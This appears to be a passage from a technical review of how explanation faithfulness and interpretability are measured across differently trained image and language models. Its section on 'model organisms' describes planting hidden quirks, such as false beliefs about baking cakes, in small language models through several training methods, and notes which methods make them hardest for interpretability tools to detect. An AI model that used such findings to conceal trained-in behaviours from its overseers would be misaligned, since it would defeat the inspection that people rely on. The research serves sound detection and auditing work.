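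The text experiments had a similar problem. GPT-2 has no token for a missing word, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text marker instead. The model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were then about the same, as if the order of removal made no difference. They suspect that a marker in the middle of a sentence disrupted the model whichever word it replaced.

### When faithfulness metrics disagree

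Infidelity, another common metric, treats the attribution scores as a prediction of how the output will change. If $\phi$ is the list of scores, $s$ the network's output and $I$ a random change that the experimenter subtracts from the input, then

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the change that the scores predict, and the bracket contains the actual change. Lower infidelity is better.

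Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. In their example, a model with four features has an output of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They calculate infidelity from these single removals. Comprehensiveness here is the fall in output when the two highest-scored features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those two remain.

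| Scores of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But the features interact. Features 3 and 4 each seem unimportant alone, yet removing both lowers the output by 19, so the third explanation has the highest comprehensiveness. Features 2 and 3 support the prediction best when the other two are missing, which favours the second explanation.

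Shanklin and colleagues conclude that none of the three metrics is correct in general. An explanation is "faithful" if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of scores does not specify what that claim is. Comprehensiveness suits a map meant to show what a network needs for its prediction, and sufficiency suits one meant to show what is enough for it. They argue that the choice of metric must be justified by how the explanation will be used.

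In a model that only adds up the contributions of its features, the true contributions are the best explanation by all three metrics. The amount of disagreement between the metrics therefore depends on the network, and a training method could change it by changing how features interact. Edin and colleagues suspect that interactions also distort metrics based on correlation, such as the faithfulness correlation. These metrics are unaffected by the scale of the output, but the highest score an explanation can achieve may still differ between networks.

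Experiments confirm that the disagreement is common but not universal. In *DocXEval*, AOPC's rankings of attribution methods for document-reading models agreed strongly with those of several other metrics, including sufficiency and the faithfulness correlation, while infidelity's rankings agreed with none of them. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) introduces a metric that builds a predictor from the explanations and tests it on new data. On average, this metric's rankings of four attribution methods had a correlation of 0.45 with the faithfulness correlation's rankings and 0.43 with infidelity's.

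The broadest evidence for images comes from Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*. They applied more than a dozen attribution methods and a similar number of metrics to eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations, but versions of the same metric that replaced removed pixels differently usually agreed. For the deletion metric on ImageNet, correlations between versions ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

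Most metrics also ranked the methods differently from one image to the next, so averages over a few images are unreliable. Results also differed between datasets. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but lost on most handwritten digits. Gevaert and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to the dataset. But they used a small convolutional network for the digits and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so the change of network could also be responsible.

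Their version of infidelity corrects for differences in scale between explanation methods, but not between networks. It multiplies each map by the factor that best fits its predictions to the changes in the network's output, so a method with large attribution scores has no disadvantage. The error still depends on the scale of the network's output, and doubling all logits makes it four times as large. Dividing by the average squared change in the output would remove this effect and give a score between 0 and 1.

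### A protocol for comparing networks

Gevaert and colleagues recommend a series of steps for choosing an attribution method for a given dataset and network. Some of these steps can be used to compare differently trained networks, but this also requires other controls.

1. Match the networks' accuracy. Otherwise, a difference in scores may only reflect the robust networks' lower accuracy. A smaller perturbation budget narrows the gap, as does training on both altered and unaltered images. If the gap remains, the experimenter can train each kind of network at several strengths and compare the scores at levels of accuracy that both kinds reach.

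2. Train several networks of each kind, with different random seeds. Edin and colleagues point out that even small differences in parameters can shift the limits of AOPC, so each of these networks needs its own normalisation. The seeds also show how much the scores vary when the training objective stays the same. With one standard and one robust network, thousands of images can establish precisely how those two differ, but not whether the training objective caused the difference.

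3. Use only images that all the networks classify correctly, so that classification errors do not distort the comparison. The selection favours easy images, however, and explanations are often most useful when a network is wrong. Maps of wrong predictions therefore deserve a separate analysis.

4. Apply several attribution methods, including at least one that does not use gradients. Adversarial training mainly changes input gradients, and its benefits often disappear with other methods. Before the comparison, the experimenter should replace each network's weights with random ones and drop any method whose maps stay similar, since such a method cannot reveal differences between networks. Gevaert and colleagues found that the result of this test depends on the dataset. XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets, so the test needs repeating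 for each comparison.

5. Bring the maps to a common size before measuring stability, because otherwise a network with smaller gradients looks more stable. Gevaert and colleagues scale each map to a length of 1. Dividing by the largest score is more common but less reliable. As *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) explains, the maximum varies a lot from sample to sample. A single noisy pixel that doubles the maximum would halve every other score in the map.

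6. Score random maps on every network, using the same images and the same replacement for missing pixels. This shows what each network's scores would be by chance. Scattered random pixels are not enough, because clustered pixels remove information differently, so some of the random maps should be as smooth as the real ones. Gevaert and colleagues suggest an edge detector as a stricter baseline. For comparing networks, it has the further advantage that its map of an image is the same for every network. If the edge map scores better on the robust network than on the standard one, the difference must come from the networks' responses and not from their explanations. Where the best possible score is affordable, as with 16 patches, the experimenter can also express each result as a position between chance and that limit.

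7. Report sparsity, stability, localisation and faithfulness separately, with more than one faithfulness metric. A combined score would hide conflicts between them, and its result would depend on arbitrary weights. The experimenter should choose the metrics before seeing the results, according to what the maps are for, because with so many metrics it is easy to find one that favours either network. Sarpong and Commey also ask researchers to state the assumptions behind each attribution method. Without these details, another group could repeat the experiment with the same networks and get a different ranking.

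## How are differently trained language models compared?

Researchers have also claimed that certain kinds of training make language models easier to explain. For text classifiers, most of the evidence comes from deleting words, and the scores depend on the model as well as on the explanation. Two newer designs hold the models' behaviour fixed. In one, researchers plant the same behaviour in many models and measure how readily interpretability tools reveal it. In the other, they measure how small a part of a model can perform a task at a set loss.

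### Adversarial changes to text

Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text swap, add or delete whole words or letters until the prediction changes, for example by replacing "film" with "movie". Searching through possible replacements is slow, and adversarial training often alters the model's embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside it. Because embeddings are continuous, the attacker can follow the gradient as with pixels, but an altered embedding usually matches no real word.

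Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, use a variant called virtual adversarial training. The attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ to the embeddings that moves the output furthest from the output for the unaltered text:

$$\max_\delta\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. Training adds this maximum to the ordinary loss, along with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient.

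### Three claims of better explanations

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare AOPC scores across models without normalising them by the lowest and highest scores possible for each model. The eleven include Li and colleagues' study and two others that train text classifiers to have better explanations.

The earliest of the three is by Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They add a layer that randomly keeps or blanks out each word during training, and the layer learns a separate probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary. Training maximises

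$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid R, x)\big] + \beta\,H(R \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the list of words kept and $H$ is its entropy, which is highest when every word has a 50% chance of staying. A word's probability therefore moves away from 50% only if that helps the prediction. In a model trained on Yelp reviews, the most important sentiment words ended up above 80% and the most common words near 50%. After training, the model multiplies each embedding by its word's probability, so common words reach the rest of the network at about half strength.

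Chen and Ji trained three architectures on seven datasets, with and without word masks. They used LIME and an estimate of Shapley values to find the five most important words in each text, deleted them, and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. The drop was larger with masks in 39 of 42 comparisons. For the language model BERT on film reviews, masks increased the drop from 35.9 to 46.9 percentage points when LIME chose the words. The model with masks was slightly more accurate in all 21 pairs, so lower accuracy cannot explain the result.

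However, a model that receives most words at half strength probably depends more on the remaining ones. Deleting five of those would then do more damage, even if LIME ranked the words no better than before. This score can differ greatly between models. On a set of short questions, the fall for LIME was 59 points with an ordinary BERT and 12 points with an ordinary LSTM, an older kind of network. LIME is unlikely to be five times as faithful to BERT as to the LSTM.

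*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) trains a model's attention weights to serve as the explanation. One version rewards the model during training if its loss rises when the highest-scored words are removed, and another if its loss stays low when only those words are kept. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.323, compared with 0.148 for Integrated Gradients, the best of the standard explanation methods. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.040, compared with 0.130 for ordinary attention.

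This is weak evidence of better explanations, because the training optimises almost the same quantity the test measures. A model can raise its comprehensiveness by becoming more sensitive to missing words, which could raise the scores of other explanation methods too. Training for comprehensiveness also lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. When Xie and colleagues trained a model for several criteria at once, it did worse on each than a model trained for that criterion alone.

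### Comparing the gains with a random order

Li and colleagues partly correct their scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class for the full text, $p(r)$ the probability when only the highest-scored words $r$ remain, $p(x_{\setminus r})$ the probability without those words, and $p(\varnothing)$ the probability for an empty text. Leaving aside cases where the probability rises, their scores are

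$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(r) - p(\varnothing)}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r})}{p(x) - p(\varnothing)}$$

Higher scores are better on both measures. Like dividing by the output for the intact input, this adjustment removes a constant difference in confidence between models but not the effect of how many words each model uses.

Li and colleagues also scored a random ordering of the words, which lets readers separate changes in the model from changes in the explanations. The table shows sufficiency for an ordinary BERT before the slash and for their model after it.

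| Dataset | Random order | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.71 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.36 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 0.80 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 0.23 / 0.35 | 0.25 / 0.53 | 0.29 / 0.82 |
| Amazon, pantry goods | 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.19 / 0.82 |
| Amazon, instruments | 0.16 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.58 | 0.21 / 0.82 |

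On the pantry reviews, the score for Integrated Gradients nearly doubled, but the score for a random order rose even more. The robust model's explanations did slightly worse than chance, so the apparent gain came from the model. On the instrument reviews, comprehensiveness fell from 0.29 to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.26 to 0.16 for the random order. The margin between them stayed at 0.03, so the apparent loss also came from the model.

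Other gains remain after this check. DeepLIFT's margin over the random order grew on every dataset in the table, and Integrated Gradients' margin grew on the film and Yelp reviews. Most of the improvement on SST seems to come from the robustness training. Removing it lowered DeepLIFT's sufficiency from 0.71 to 0.42, while removing the other component, which aligns the model's attention with Integrated Gradients scores, lowered it only to 0.64. Measuring how much more faithful the explanations became would still require normalising these gains by each model's best possible score.

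Li and colleagues found that robust training made explanations more consistent between models, a result that does not depend on the size of the output. They trained each kind of model from four random starting points and compared the top quarter of words in the explanations. The overlap (shared words divided by all words in either set) averaged 0.49 for the robust models and 0.36 for the ordinary ones. Two random quarters would overlap by about 0.14.

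### Models that react differently to missing words

The random order may have scored better because the second component of Li and colleagues' training also masks words. Their model is therefore trained on incomplete texts, while the ordinary BERT is fine-tuned only on complete ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require both that an explanation predicts the effects of changing the input and that training has prepared the model for the kind of change used in the test.

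Two versions of the same language model can differ greatly in how unusual they find masked text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared a Gemma model fine-tuned to classify texts with a version trained to follow general instructions. They called an altered sentence unusual if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. After they masked the most important words in film reviews, at most 0.5% of the sentences were unusual for the fine-tuned model, compared with 93% to 99% for the instruction-trained one. A masking test would therefore measure rather different things in the two models.

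Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model rewrite the important words so that the sentence stays fluent but favours a different class. They start with the top 10% of words and add 10% at a time until the prediction changes or they reach 50%. A good explanation should need fewer changes. With their smallest rewriting model, under 2% of the sentences were unusual for either version of Gemma. This makes the altered texts fairer, but a model with less confident predictions may still need fewer changes, whatever the quality of its explanations.

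### Planting the same behaviour in different ways

A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show a chosen behaviour, so that they know what an interpretability tool should find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how the behaviour is trained. They built 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model organism has one of three quirks: it treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true (such as advice to use frozen butter), favours Italian dishes when the topic is food, or mentions submarines when the topic is military.

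They instilled each quirk in four main ways:

- Preference training after the model is finished. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of responses and trains it to favour one of them, here the one with the quirk.
- Training on transcripts in which an assistant shows the quirk.
- Training on synthetic documents, such as news articles, that contain the quirk indirectly.
- Integrated DPO, which repeats the model's original preference training with the quirk added to less than 2.5% of the data. This is meant to resemble how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice.

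The first three each have an unmixed version, which uses only quirk data, and a mixed version, which adds an equal amount of unrelated data. That gives seven variants of each quirk. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the responses of models with a quirk. Each student started from whichever of the two base models the quirky model did not use.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the variants showed it about equally often. They measured this on 435 prompts about the relevant topic, using another language model as the judge. Almost all variants were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The match was close for submarines, which appeared in 75% to 81% of responses in the main OLMo models, but proportionally looser for Italian food, where rates ranged from 9%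 to 15%, compared with 3% before training.

They also tested the models on unrelated prompts, where the quirk appeared in at most 1% of responses from the models in the main results. As another check, they had a language model try to guess the quirk from ordinary responses alone. It did too well on the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so they left those models out of the main results.

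### How easily the tools found the quirk

Szablewski and colleagues used four tools, mostly on the difference between a model's internal activations and those of the model it was trained from:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words. A second language model guesses the quirk from the descriptions, and the score is the share of correct guesses.
- Activation steering amplifies the difference while the model writes. A language model guesses the quirk from the resulting texts, and a judge rates the guess from 1 to 5.
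- The logit lens converts activations into probabilities for words. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100.
- The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

The effect of the training method was large. The table shows the logit lens scores for the OLMo submarine models at the last layer.

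| Training | Responses with submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The highest score is 20 times the lowest, which belongs to the model whose output mentions submarines most often. The ranking changes one layer earlier, where the model trained on unmixed transcripts has the lowest score of the five, at 0.003.

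No training method was consistently the easiest to interpret across quirks, tools and base models. The most consistent finding is that integrated DPO came last or second to last with activation oracles and steering. This may be partly because the integrated model's activation difference includes the effects of a great deal of ordinary training, which could obscure the quirk. The integrated submarine model went through about 385,000 training examples after its starting point, compared with 368 for the unmixed DPO model.

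Students were even harder to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41% in the trained models themselves. For students of models with DPO training, the figure was below 6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the artificial style of quirk data leaves traces that make a model easier to interpret, and that students lack these traces because they learn from a model's ordinary responses.

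Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy clearly fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Earlier work had found that adding even one unrelated example for every ten about the quirk made the quirk harder to detect.

The submarine models were generally harder to interpret when Szablewski and colleagues replaced rewritten human preference data with fully synthetic pairs, although they showed the quirk about as often (68% against 77% for the models trained on mixed transcripts).

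Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance does not explain the gaps between methods. But the researchers tested this only on the cake models, whose quirk the tools rarely found, so the scores could not have varied much.

### Counting the connections in a circuit

A more direct approach is to train a model to have a simpler structure. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This regularises the network with a hard constraint instead of a penalty.

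The researchers then look for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that can perform a task. Each of the 20 tasks is a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The search switches off neurons and other small components by fixing each at its average activation, and keeps the smallest set that achieves a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The main score is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

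Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. The ratio was about the same whichever target loss the researchers chose. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on these components.

With the task loss held fixed, neither circuit can be small merely because it does the task badly. Matching the models' loss on ordinary code also prevents a weak model from looking simple because it has learned less. But the complete models may still differ in task loss. If one starts at 0.01 and the other at 0.14, the first can lose many components before its task loss reaches 0.15, while the second can lose hardly any.

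Counting connections also favours the sparse model by construction. In a dense model, a circuit of ten neurons that each read from ten channels has 100 connections. If each neuron in the sparse model reads from only two of those channels, the same 20 components have 20 connections. The result is still informative, because the sparse model could have needed many more components to make up for its missing connections. Counting components too would show how much of the 16-fold difference is due to the constraint itself.

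Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They also worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. One circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the full model made these mistakes. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting how a model behaves on new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit.

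Sparser models are less capable than denser ones of the same total size. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### What each measure holds constant

| Measure | The same for both models | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Inputs, explanation method, way of removing features | Confidence, number of features used, reaction to incomplete inputs |
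| Normalised AOPC | The above, and the scale from worst to best possible score | Reaction to incomplete inputs, how well the explanation method suits the model |
| Detection of a planted quirk | The quirk, roughly how often it appears, the tool | Where the model represents the quirk, what else the training changed |
| Circuit size | Loss on ordinary text, task, loss of the circuit | Task loss of the complete model, connections per component, success of the search |

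An experimenter who plants a quirk in a language model knows what a tool should find. Saliency metrics for photographs lack such a known answer, although BlockMNIST provides one for images. A tool that misses a quirk appearing in 80% of relevant responses has failed, but this does not show that the model is uninterpretable, because another tool might still find the quirk.

The deletion test removes a set number of features and measures the damage, whereas the circuit search sets the permitted damage and counts what is left. Researchers could also set a permitted loss and count pixels, as effective complexity does, but only for networks with similar losses. The standard ResNet-50 has an average confidence of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56, which correspond to losses of about 0.12 and 0.58 on a correctly classified image. The robust network could not meet a target of 0.15 even with every pixel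 in place. Both networks could meet a target of 0.60, but the standard one could lose far more of the image before its loss rose that high.
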